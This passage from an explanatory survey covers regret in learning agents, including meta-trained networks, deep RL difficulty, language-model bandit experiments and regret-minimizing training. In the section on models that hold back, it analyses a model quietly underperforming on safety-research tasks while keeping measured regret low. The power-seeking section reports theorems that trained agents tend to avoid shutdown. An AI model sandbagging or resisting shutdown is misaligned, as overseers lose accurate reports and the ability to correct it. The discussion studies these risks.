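Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on the output of random computer programs, to approximate an ideal predictor that weights programs by length, as AIXI does. The ideal predictor's predictions can't be computed, so the researchers compared the networks with a loose benchmark based on the length of the program behind each sequence, and all the networks beat it. Transformers trained on this data also became slightly more accurate on other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. In theory, training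 would lead to the ideal predictor if the network could represent it and training could find it, but the paper calls these assumptions unrealistic.

Later work has extended these results:

- In *From Memories to Maps* (2025), a transformer meta-trained on navigation tasks did better than standard Q-learning agents with the same experience. The paper credits what the transformer had learned from earlier tasks, such as how to infer which action reverses another.
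- *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces* (2026) proves that meta-training drives another type of network towards Bayes-optimal prediction in the limit.
- *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) changed the meta-training procedure and got agents that respond to risk and act differently when they lack knowledge. A network's Bayes-optimality therefore depends on how developers train it.

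In all these experiments, the finished network is the learner, and the researchers chose its prior by choosing the tasks. Kosoy's claim also covers the training process, which starts with random weights and often has only one environment to learn from. Any prior in that process has to come from the network's design and from gradient descent. Grau-Moya and colleagues cite evidence that untrained networks are already biased towards simple functions, and this supports Kosoy's claim more directly than the experiments do.

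### Small errors on average, large errors in rare tasks

Training never makes a network exactly Bayes-optimal. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how much this matters for prediction. Suppose a network's total prediction loss, averaged over the prior, is at most η bits above the lowest possible. In an environment with prior probability w, its squared prediction errors then add up to at most about

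1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

The first term applies even to a perfect Bayesian, and the second comes from imperfect training. If η is 0.01 and w is one in a thousand, both terms are about 10. If w is instead one in a million, the first is about 20 and the second is 10,000.

A better proof couldn't remove the second term. Suppose a sequence has a one-in-a-million chance under the prior of starting in a certain way. A network could predict perfectly except after this opening, where it treats the next 10,000 bits as coin tosses. Each of these predictions adds at most one bit of loss, so the average loss rises by at most 10,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.01 bits. But in an environment that always starts this way and is otherwise predictable, the network makes all 10,000 bad predictions. Li and Teng prove that under a prior over all computable environments, infinitely many environments allow errors of this size.

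Kosoy's claim is compatible with any finite run of mistakes, including these bad predictions, so it implies little about performance on an uncommon task. The extra error averaged over the prior is only of order η, so a network can do very well on broad benchmarks and badly on rare tasks. If a new distribution makes no environment more than C times as common as in training, the extra error is at most of order log C + Cη. Li and Teng see this as a reason to add training data for tasks that are rare but important.

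### Which games can deep reinforcement learning solve?

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, tested whether existing bounds predict the difficulty of learning from scratch. They collected 155 deterministic environments made from Atari games, other video games and small grid worlds. They used a program to list every state, tens of millions in some environments, so that they could calculate the bounds exactly. They ran two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, for five million steps in each environment. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 of them and DQN in 117.

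The bounds limit the number of steps an algorithm needs to have a 50% chance of finding an optimal policy. This number is closely related to regret. The table compares the bounds with PPO's results. The "typical error" is the median factor by which a bound differed from the number of steps PPO needed, in the environments PPO solved.

| Predictor | Rank correlation with PPO's steps | Typical error | Accuracy in predicting whether PPO succeeds |
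|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case over all environments | 0.24 | 72 billion times | 63% |
| Time for random play to try every action in every state | 0.35 | 6.3 million times | 72% |
| Optimistic exploration, as in UCB | 0.26 | 20 times | 67% |
| How far ahead the agent must consider rewards | 0.69 | 110,000 times | 75% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 times | 86% |
| DQN's measured results | 0.77 | 2.3 times | 85% |

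The worst-case bound is almost useless, because always predicting success would have been right 61% of the time. The bound for optimistic exploration gives roughly the right number of steps but ranks environments poorly by difficulty. PPO and DQN explore at random, so a bound for an optimistic algorithm doesn't describe them.

Laidlaw and colleagues introduced the effective horizon based on their observation that, in 104 of the 155 environments, an agent can act optimally by always choosing the action that would be best if all its later actions were random. PPO solved 80 of these 104 environments but only 15 of the other 51.

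A 20-step version of the password game shows why this helps. If the agent is rewarded only for the whole password, typing the first bit correctly and the rest at random succeeds once in 524,288 attempts on average, while getting the first bit wrong never succeeds. The correct first bit is therefore better even when the rest are random, but the agent needs hundreds of thousands of attempts to find this out. If each correct bit instead earns a reward of 1, the correct first bit raises the average total reward by 1, and a few dozen attempts are enough to notice.

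The effective horizon is

H = k + log_A(m),

where A is the number of actions, k is the number of steps for which the agent tries every possible sequence of actions, and m is the number of random continuations it needs after each sequence. A simple algorithm that works this way needs about T² · A^H steps, where T is the length of an episode. In the password game, k is 1. H is about 20 when only the whole password earns a reward, and about 6 when each bit does.

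For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon H is at most 10.2. With three actions, this gives a bound of about 180 million training steps, compared with more than 10²⁵ in the worst case. PPO and DQN needed fewer than 1.5 million, so even the new bound is more than 100 times too high. The effective horizon also predicts the effect of adding intermediate rewards only moderately well. Its predictions correlated with the actual change at 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The older bound based on how far ahead the agent must look did better for DQN, at 0.70.

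In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues made the same games random by giving each step a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. Their algorithm, SQIRL, plays at random, trains a neural network to predict the resulting reward, and then looks a few steps ahead. It solved 69 of the 155 environments, while PPO solved 96 and DQN solved 76. SQIRL solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve. The number of steps it needed correlated more strongly with PPO's (0.83) than DQN's did (0.48). However, the researchers tuned SQIRL separately for each environment, and they present it as a way to understand deep reinforcement learning rather than as a practical competitor.

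These results suggest that a natural prior would have to favour environments that are simple and in which random play soon reveals which actions are good. Simplicity alone isn't enough, because the two versions of the password game have descriptions of almost the same length but very different difficulty. In a related result, *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) found that a longer effective horizon went with more "incoherence" across 140 small environments. Incoherence is a flaw in policies produced by asking a sequence model to predict a successful agent's actions.

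The effective horizon leaves out neural networks' major ability to apply what they learn in one state to similar states. Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) found in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* that this ability matters a great deal. The same environment can be much harder for an agent that receives pixels than for one that receives the state as a short list of numbers. Measures such as the diameter are the same in both cases, and on their own they predicted performance poorly. A natural prior for deep networks would therefore have to account for how an environment is presented to the network as well as how it works.

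### Why the worst case is so bad for neural networks

Bounds that depend on the number of states are useless for games with millions of possible screens. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes alternatives, most of them from 2017 to 2021, that measure the complexity of an environment's underlying structure. But according to Laidlaw and colleagues, even the broadest of these require environments with a lot of linear or similarly simple structure.

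A single artificial neuron shows why it's hard to do without such assumptions. Suppose each arm of a bandit is a point x on a sphere in d dimensions, and its reward is

max(0, w·x − ½),

where w is an unknown point on the same sphere. An arm gives a reward only if it lies within 60 degrees of w. On an ordinary globe, this region covers a quarter of the surface, so the agent soon finds it. In 100 dimensions it covers less than four millionths, and in 1,000 dimensions less than 10⁻⁵⁴. All other arms give exactly zero, so a failed attempt tells the agent only that w isn't near that arm. This is the password game again, although the neuron has only d unknown weights and there is no noise.

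In *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Yang and Ma (2021) proved a hardness result of this kind for one-layer networks. They concluded that theorists should aim for a weaker guarantee, that the agent reaches a policy no small change can improve. Conserva and colleagues describe the same difficulty in terms of the eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest series of tests in which earlier results still leave the next one uncertain. This dimension can be exponentially large even for shallow networks, so by this measure all the commonly used environments would count as hopelessly hard.

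The worst case is pessimistic because a class of networks contains easy problems as well as hard ones. If we remove the ½ from the formula, half of all arms give a reward, and the agent can work out w from about d of those rewards. Both problems have the same number of weights, so a bound that depends only on the size of the network can't distinguish them. An average over a prior could distinguish them if the prior assigned little probability to neurons that output zero on almost every input.

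### Networks too wide to learn features

Theorists can prove regret bounds for neural networks if they assume that the network is extremely wide, with a huge number of neurons in each layer. Each weight then has to move only slightly during training, because many tiny changes add up. For such small changes, the network's output is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x) · (θ − θ₀).

Here θ₀ contains the initial weights, θ the current ones, and g(x) describes how the output for input x responds to small changes in the initial weights. Since g(x) stays fixed, the network behaves like a linear model with very many fixed features, so the agent can calculate margins of error and explore optimistically, as UCB does. *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (Zhou, Li and Gu, 2020) uses this approach to prove a regret bound of order d̃√T, ignoring logarithms. The "effective dimension"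 d̃ measures how many independent directions among the features matter for the inputs the agent sees. The bound is useful only if d̃ stays well below √T.

The assumption that makes the proof work also removes much of what makes deep learning effective. Real networks change their features during training, for example by developing neurons that respond to a particular object on the screen. A very wide network of this kind keeps the features it got from its random initial weights. If a reward depends on the cube of one weighted sum of 100 inputs, the cube expands to 171,700 terms. A network whose fixed features favour no particular direction has to fit those terms more or less separately, while a network that can adjust its features mainly has to find the 100 weights.

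SQIRL's theorem doesn't need this assumption. It covers networks that learn features, provided that the environment has a short effective horizon and that training fits the network to its data well enough. But the number of steps it guarantees is enormous. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for neural networks is

k · 5^k · T³ · d · A^H / ε,

where d measures the complexity of the network, H is now a version of the effective horizon for random environments, and ε is the acceptable loss as a share of the highest possible reward. For a network with a million weights, d is at least about a million. With 50 steps per episode, three actions, an acceptable loss of 5% and the shortest possible horizon (k = H = 1), the bound is about 4 × 10¹³ steps. SQIRL solved its 69 environments within five million.

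The theorem also assumes that training succeeds, without proving that gradient descent will make it succeed. Li and Teng's bounds for networks trained on finite data likewise take the error left by imperfect training as given. To turn either result into a guarantee for a particular network, somebody would have to prove a limit on that error or measure it on the tasks that matter.

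## How much regret do language models show, and can training lower it?

Researchers can calculate a language model's regret exactly in a game whose payoffs they set. They describe the game in words, tell the model the result of each choice and ask for the next one. The model's weights stay fixed, so it learns only from the text it receives. The results cover only a finite number of rounds in a few chosen games.

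### Testing for sublinear regret

In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed two tests for sublinear regret in finite data because they knew of no principled way to check for it. One counts how often the average regret per round falls from one round to the next, and calculates how likely so many falls would be if a coin toss decided each change. The other fits a curve of the form c · T^β to the total regret and checks whether β is below 1.

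Neither test can establish how regret grows in the limit. Suppose a model's regret is 10 in the first round and 0.1 in every later round. Its average regret after T rounds is 0.1 + 9.9/T, which falls every round. Over 25 rounds, the average falls 24 times in a row, which has a probability of about one in 17 million if each rise or fall is a coin toss. The fitted β is below 0.2. Both tests therefore indicate sublinear regret, but the regret is linear because the average never drops below 0.1.

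A good algorithm can also have a high β over a short run. UCB's regret on a fixed set of slot machines grows only logarithmically (*Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, 2026), so its fitted β should approach zero in a long enough experiment. But in bandit experiments of 50 or 100 rounds in *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents* (Park, Chen and colleagues, 2025), UCB's β ranged from 0.44 to 0.81. In one of these experiments, GPT-4o mini's β was 0.73, lower than UCB's 0.81, although only UCB has a proved bound.

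### GPT-4 against changing losses

In their main experiments, Park, Liu and colleagues had a model assign a probability to each action, then showed it the loss that every action would have produced. They compared the model's total loss with that of the best single action in hindsight. They tested GPT-4 and several other models of the time on losses that varied randomly, rose or fell steadily, or followed a wave. In most cases the models passed the tests for sublinear regret, and GPT-4 sometimes did better than standard algorithms with proven regret bounds.

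The models also did well in repeated games against each other, including 50 random games with three players and 50 with four. In longer experiments of 500 rounds, GPT-4o received only the total past loss of each action. When the losses were random, its β was about 0.85, compared with 0.60 to 0.64 for follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL), a standard algorithm that gradually shifts towards the actions with the lowest past losses.

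GPT-4 even handled a sequence designed to defeat simple learners, in which one action has a loss of 10, the other has a loss of 0, and the two swap every round. Always choosing the same action gives an average loss of about 5 per round, so a model that predicts the swaps can have negative regret. But GPT-4 failed when the pattern was less regular. The actions still swapped every round, but one loss was between 9 and 10 and the other shrank over time.

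The model also failed against an opponent that saw its probabilities each round, then assigned a loss of 10 to the action it favoured and 0 to the other. A model that gives its favourite a probability of 90% has an expected loss of 9 per round against this opponent. The two actions' losses sum to 10 each round, so one action must average 5 or less, and the model's regret grows by at least 4 per round on average. FTRL avoids this by keeping its probabilities close together and changing them slowly.

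Park, Liu and colleagues suggest why a model trained only to predict text might often have low regret. Suppose its training text contains noisy evidence about several options, followed by the choice of someone who knew which was best. Under idealized assumptions, a model that predicts these choices perfectly acts as if it added random noise to each option's total past loss and picked the lowest, a known algorithm with sublinear regret. When fitted to GPT-4's choices, an algorithm of this kind predicted GPT-4's regret well where GPT-4 succeeded but not where it failed.

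### Models that stop exploring

A model in a bandit problem sees only the payoff of the arm it chose, so it has to explore. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models do this with five arms, presented as buttons. One paid out 60% of the time and each of the others 40%. The study tried 48 combinations of prompt and settings with GPT-3.5, 32 with Llama 2 and 10 with GPT-4, usually for 100 rounds.

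The only combination that worked was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summary of each button's average payoff, and a request to reason step by step. Most of the others often stopped trying the best button, and a few kept choosing all the buttons about equally often. The table shows some of the results for 100 rounds. The median shortfall is how much less the median run earned than the 60 expected from always pressing the best button.

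| Method | Median shortfall | Runs that never chose the best button in the last 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 9.0 | 2% |
| Always the best average so far | 12.0 | 48% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 7.4 | 50% |
| GPT-4, the combination that worked | 10.6 | 0% |

The basic prompt earned the most reward, but this may be due to chance, because it had only 10 runs and the total reward from pressing a single button 100 times typically varies by about 5 from run to run. Half of its runs had also stopped choosing the best button. A run that stays that way loses 0.2 per round indefinitely, while most of UCB's losses from exploration come early. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues extended the basic prompt to 500 rounds, GPT-4 earned much less than UCB, and more than 60% of its runs had stopped choosing the best button.

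This is why they relied on signs of failed exploration instead of reward. These signs are evidence of what will happen later, but not proof, since a model could still return to the neglected button in round 10,000.

### Knowing what to do without doing it

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of such failures in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2. With ten arms and 50 steps, the smallest model tried 40% of the arms on average and the two larger ones 65%. The models soon settled on the best arm they had seen. When one arm was repeated many times in the history, the smallest model also tended to copy it, choosing that arm 96% of the time regardless of its reward, while the largest model did so 14% of the time.

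The largest model was then asked to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each arm's score and act on the result. It identified the right arm in 87% of its calculations. After a correct calculation, it chose that arm only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the highest-scoring arm among those it had already tried. A model's explanation of a low-regret algorithm is therefore poor evidence that the model will follow that algorithm.

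Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning and rewards lowered regret in both trained models and raised the share of arms the smallest model tried by about 12 percentage points. An extra reward for trying a new arm raised that share further, from 50% to 70%. Making the largest model try every arm once, with no training, brought it close to UCB. This suggests that the model could use information about the arms but didn't explore enough to gather it.

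With 20 arms, the larger models had lower regret than UCB, but Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the short experiment. UCB spends 20 of its 50 steps trying each arm once, which leaves it little time to use what it learned.

### Tests of 2026 models

These results describe models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. Researchers still use bandit problems as a test, and *DORA Explorer* (2026) calls them a minimal "unit test" for methods that make language models explore. But few regret measurements have been published for the strongest models of late 2026.

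*Semantic Bandits* (2026) tested three lighter models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, on bandits whose arms had helpful or misleading names. The table shows their normalized regret at turn 9 in an abstract bandit problem with three arms.

| Model | Helpful names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.13 | 0.27 |

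Gemini tried nearly every arm, so misleading names hurt its performance less. In a version about clothing, OLMo tried only one arm per run and had a regret of 1.00 when the names were misleading.

On these figures, Qwen has lower average regret than Gemini if fewer than one problem in five has misleading names, and higher average regret otherwise. A model that trusts names has a useful prior when most labels are accurate, but Gemini has lower regret in the worst case.

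### Training on regret itself

Developers usually teach a model to make good decisions by showing it the right actions. Park, Liu and colleagues proposed a "regret loss", which trains the model to reduce its regret directly, without such examples. Ideally, training would minimize the worst regret over all possible sequences of losses, but finding the worst sequence is usually too hard. Their method instead samples several sequences and gives more weight to those with high regret, for example by weighting each in proportion to its regret raised to the power k. If two sequences have regrets of 10 and 20, the second gets twice the weight of the first when k = 1 and 1,024 times the weight when k = 10.

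As the number of samples and k grow, the regret loss provably approaches the worst-case regret. When both are large, a network that minimizes this loss has close to the lowest worst-case regret its design allows, provided there is enough training data and training finds the minimum.

Park, Liu and colleagues also worked out what minimizes the regret loss for a very simple network, a single layer of linear attention that chooses a point in a ball. They proved that, for a basic version of the loss and under some conditions on the training data, every global minimum gives follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL) once the network's output is projected back into the ball. Attention, the central operation in a transformer, computes a weighted sum of earlier inputs. If the inputs are past losses and all the weights are equal, the output is a multiple of the total past loss, which is what FTRL needs.

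In experiments, small transformers trained with the regret loss had sublinear regret on the two kinds of sequence on which GPT-4 had failed. In repeated games, GPT-4 still had lower regret than these transformers.

Choosing among separate actions is harder to analyse, because the output must be a set of probabilities. Park and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*, study a network that gives each action a probability proportional to

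e^(−k · L),

where L is the action's total past loss and k controls how strongly the network reacts. With k = 0.1 and past losses of 20 and 30, the probabilities are about 73% and 27%. This rule is a known algorithm called smoothed fictitious play. If k is of order 1/√T, its regret is of order √T for any bounded losses, ignoring logarithms. Park and Ozdaglar prove that the regret loss has a stationary point at which the network follows exactly this rule, with k of that order.

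A similar result holds for swap regret, which measures how much better an agent would have done by replacing one action with another throughout, such as playing paper whenever it played rock. A network with several attention units in parallel has a stationary point that implements a standard algorithm for this stricter measure.

### What a stationary point leaves open

At a stationary point, the gradient of the loss is zero, so gradient descent that starts there stays there. But the point need not be a minimum. For example, x² − y² has a stationary point at (0, 0), which is a minimum if only x can change. If y moves even slightly away from zero, gradient descent carries it further away.

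Park and Ozdaglar prove that their point is a local minimum when only k can change, but the network has many other parameters. There may also be other stationary points with higher regret. Park and Ozdaglar state that they prove neither global optimality nor convergence of training.

They therefore tested where training ends up by training the one-layer network from three random starts, with three actions and 20 rounds. On average, shifting only 2.7% of the total probability between actions would make the trained networks' probabilities match those of smoothed fictitious play. Transformers with two and four layers also learned, reaching regrets of about 4.4 and 4.3 after 20 rounds, compared with 7.0 for choosing at random. But no theorem identifies the algorithm these deeper networks use.

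Stronger results about training exist for a related task. In *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026) use a theorem that a single linear attention layer, trained to predict the values of actions, reaches a global minimum from suitable starting weights. The theorem assumes unlimited data and infinitely small training steps. To show that accurate predictions produce good decisions, Zhang and colleagues must also assume that the predictions stay accurate in the situations the agent's own choices create.

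### Learning from the best runs

For full-sized language models, Park, Chen and colleagues used a simpler method. They had a model play the same game several times, kept the runs with the lowest regret, and trained the model to imitate those runs, including the written reasoning. They then repeated the process. The method requires knowing the true payoffs only during training.

The table gives results for bandits with three arms, after training on games of 25 rounds.

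| Model | Rounds | Highest regret, before → after | β, before → after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b | 50 | 195 → 172 | 0.76 → 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 228 → 187 | 0.69 → 0.59 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 173 → 144 | 0.73 → 0.70 | 0.089 |

Every figure improved, but the evidence is weak. A p-value of 0.28 means that if training had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large between the two distributions of final regret 28% of the time. Qwen's highest regret was still more than three times UCB's. Some results were clearer when the model saw the payoffs of all the actions. GPT-4o mini's average regret over 25 rounds fell from 22.3 to 17.1 on one type of reward, but only from 27.4 to 25.6 on another.

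Selecting low-regret runs can also reward luck. Suppose a model picks one of two slot machines at random and never switches. Half its runs have zero regret, and imitating them teaches the model to pick a machine and stay with it. Low regret in one run therefore doesn't show that the model used a good method. This wasn't the main effect in the tests on Gemma and Qwen, where exploration improved.

Training can also use the regret of individual decisions. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) describes an attempt in poker, where a solver calculates the regret of each possible action and training rewards the model based on that regret.

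### Regret within a chain of reasoning

A model that reasons at length before answering must also choose whether to continue with one approach or try another. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, divide the reasoning into segments and ask how likely the model would be to answer correctly if it had to stop after each one. Regret is the gap between this probability and the best achievable with the same number of segments, added up over all the segments.

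For example, suppose the best achievable probabilities after three segments are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and the model's are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The model ends up as accurate as possible, but it has a regret of 0.3 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.8 because it fell short after the first two segments. Ordinary training rewards only the final answer, so it doesn't penalize this regret.

Qu and colleagues add a reward for each segment that raises the chance of a correct answer. On mathematics problems, this improved accuracy over the original model two to three times as much as ordinary training did, and the resulting model used tokens about 1.5 times as efficiently.

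The best achievable probability is usually unknown, so when Qu and colleagues studied a version of DeepSeek-R1, they could only check whether more segments made its answers more accurate. On harder problems, a majority vote over several shorter attempts often worked better than one long chain with the same amount of computation.

### When a model holds back

All these experiments assume that the model is trying to earn the reward. A model might instead put less effort into some kinds of work without saying so. For example, it could complete 20% of the items in coding tasks presented as safety research, but 30% in equivalent tasks presented as AI capabilities research.

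Regret doesn't distinguish between a model that can't do better and one that holds back. In a bandit problem, researchers know the best payoff, so they can measure high regret in both cases. In open-ended research, nobody knows how well the best policy would do, so evaluators may have to compare the model with its own best work. If the model always holds back, it lowers that baseline as well as its score, so its measured regret can be close to zero.

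Evaluators could find the gap in the coding example by comparing the model's results under the two descriptions. If the tasks are equally hard, the model performs at least 10 percentage points below its ability on those presented as safety research. The true shortfall could be larger, because a model that can complete 50% of the tasks but holds back under both descriptions could produce the same results.

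Low total regret doesn't rule out such behaviour either. If 1% of an AI system's tasks are safety research, and it loses 0.06 on each of those by holding back, this adds 600 to its regret over a million tasks. That is less than √T, which is 1,000 when T, the total number of tasks, is a million. The loss grows in proportion to T, but it exceeds √T only after about 2.8 million tasks. Training on the model's lowest-regret runs could reduce the loss, but only if the model makes a full effort in some of those runs.

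## Which conclusions about optimal agents also hold for low-regret agents?

Many theorems in alignment are about optimal agents. One way to test such a theorem is to replace "optimal" with "within a stated regret of optimal" and check whether the conclusion still holds. It does if every agent that violates it would have more than the stated regret. Theorems about what an agent must know extend well to low-regret agents, but theorems about whether an agent seeks power need extra conditions.

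### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, which they define as an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities with a known limit on its error. A transition probability is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, and that the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other.

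The agent receives its goal as an input. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The failure rate δ takes the place of regret. For every goal up to a given depth, the agent must satisfy

agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success.

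If the best policy succeeds half the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 succeeds at least 45% of the time. An optimal agent has a failure rate of 0.

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a push opens a sticky door 30% of the time, and a robot has to push it ten times. Before pushing, the robot presses a red button to bet that the door will open at most k times, or a blue button to bet that it will open more than k times. For k = 2, red wins 38% of the time and blue 62%. Pressing red would give up more than a third of the best possible chance of winning, so a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 has to press blue. For k = 3, red wins 65% of the time, so the robot has to press red.

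An observer who sees the robot switch at k = 3 can estimate the probability without watching any pushes. The formula in the proof gives (3 − ½)/10, or 0.25. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at k = 2, 3 or 4, which gives estimates from 0.15 to 0.35.

More pushes make the estimate more precise. Each push adds two sub-goals and the button adds one, so ten pushes have a depth of 21. For a transition with probability p and goals up to depth n, the error is at most

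√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The table gives this limit for p = 0.5.

| Failure rate | Depth 51 (25 attempts) | Depth 501 (250 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (optimal) | 0.100 | 0.032 |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.141 | 0.045 |
| 0.9 | 0.316 | 0.100 |

Replacing the optimal agent with one that has a failure rate of 0.1 raises the limit by only about 5%. Even an agent that succeeds a tenth as often as possible must contain a fairly accurate model if its guarantee extends to depth 501. (This formula understates the value of optimality for long goals. A sharper analysis shows that the error shrinks like 1/n for an optimal agent, but only like δ/√n for one with a small failure rate.)

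The result is weaker for rare events. If a transition has probability 0.001, the limit on the error at depth 501 with a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.002, twice the probability. An agent can therefore meet the condition while acting as if a rare accident were impossible. The theorem also shows only that the agent's policy contains the information, which the agent might not use to plan.

### Agents that fail on some goals

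The bound on the failure rate has to hold for every goal, so the guarantee no longer applies if an agent fails completely at even one. To see how much this matters, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices.

At every depth tested, the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The method's estimates were still fairly good. With goals up to depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. But Richens and colleagues had designed these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment shows that the method can recover such a model, but not how well it would work on a network trained without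 an explicit model.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved a version that needs low regret only on average and lets the agent choose at random. The average error in the transition probabilities is at most

t/√n + r/c,

plus a term of order 1/n. Here n is the number of attempts, r is the average regret as a share of the best chance of success, and t and c are linked constants that can be chosen to suit the case. With t = 1.73 and c = 0.67, an average regret of 0.1 and 250 attempts give a limit of about 0.26.

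More attempts reduce only the first term. Since c is always below 1, the limit never falls below the average regret. This is reasonable because an agent with an average regret of 0.1 can fail completely on a tenth of the goals, and those goals could all be about the same part of the environment.

The original theorem is also weaker for agents that choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to these agents, but only for failure rates below 0.5. A robot that tosses a fair coin to choose between red and blue wins at least half as often as an optimal agent on every either-or goal, but we can't learn anything about the door from its choices.

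*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an agent's actions depend only on the goal and the current state, then unless the agent is optimal, it exceeds any given failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently long goal. For example, an agent that loses 1% of the best chance of success at each sub-goal has a failure rate of about 40% at depth 51 and over 99% at depth 501. For p = 0.5, the limit on the error rises from 0.13 to 0.39, so testing this agent on longer goals makes the guarantee worse.

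### A perfect specialist can know very little

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent with only immediate goals doesn't need a world model, even if it is optimal. Such an agent only has to know which action is best. Suppose two buttons each open a door with the same probability. Pressing either one is optimal whether that probability is 1% or 99%, so we can't infer the probability from the agent's choice.

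An agent with a single long-term goal reveals only a little about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much an observer learns about an environment from a policy that is optimal for one reward function. If the observer starts with no information, they learn exactly S · log₂ A bits, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment consists of 1,900 independent probabilities. A flawed agent with many long-term goals may therefore have to know far more about its environment than an optimal agent with one.

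In 2024, Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must also have learned a causal model, which represents which variables influence which others. This result, too, allows some regret, but only if the limit on regret holds in the worst case.

Richens and colleagues point out that achieving many goals in a fixed environment requires less causal knowledge. Suppose a machine's alarm tends to sound when its temperature is high. To plan, an agent needs to know how often each action leads to each combination of temperature and alarm state. It doesn't need to know whether the heat triggers the alarm or the alarm's circuit heats the machine, unless somebody disconnects the alarm. Nayebi adds that even exact transition probabilities don't generally determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently.

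### Power-seeking without optimality

Power-seeking, which includes resisting shutdown, is a harder case. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that in environments with certain symmetries, keeping a range of options available is optimal for most reward functions. Many environments in which an agent can be shut down or destroyed have these symmetries.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) explains the argument with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man can run into a ghost and die, or survive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death is best in two of them and a fruit is best in the other four, so an optimal Pac-Man survives in four of the six. This is a count of possible goals, and developers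 don't choose goals at random.

Turner and Tadepalli then replace optimality with a condition they call retargetability. A decision rule has an adjustable input, such as a reward function. The rule is retargetable from death to fruit if, whenever an input leads it to choose death, some rearrangement of that input leads it to choose a fruit. If every input that leads to death can be rearranged into n inputs that lead to a fruit, without counting any resulting input twice, then at least n times as many inputs lead to a fruit as to death.

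The rule doesn't have to involve reward. One example takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1, so it survives for five of the six inputs. A rule that always chooses death is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Agent training is retargetable to the extent that a different reward function would have produced a different policy. Turner and Tadepalli argue that more powerful training methods will be more retargetable. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner predicts power-seeking only to the extent that learned policies optimize the reward they were trained on.

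Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, allow for an agent that has learned a different goal. Training rewards are usually consistent with many goals, and Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent has learned one of these. They prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can choose whether to shut down.

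For example, suppose an agent can switch itself off or go to one of nine rooms, and none of these ten outcomes appeared in training. The training rewards then give no information about the value of each outcome. If every ranking of the ten is equally likely, being off has a one in ten chance of being the best.

This argument still assumes the agent is optimal, but for the learned goal instead of the intended one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the agent as learning to optimize some reward function that fits its training. "Likely" also depends on how we count the possible goals, which Krakovna and Kramar leave open. Training may not select evenly among them. For instance, a network that has learned to follow instructions in many situations might also follow an instruction to switch itself off.

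### A nearly optimal agent that accepts death

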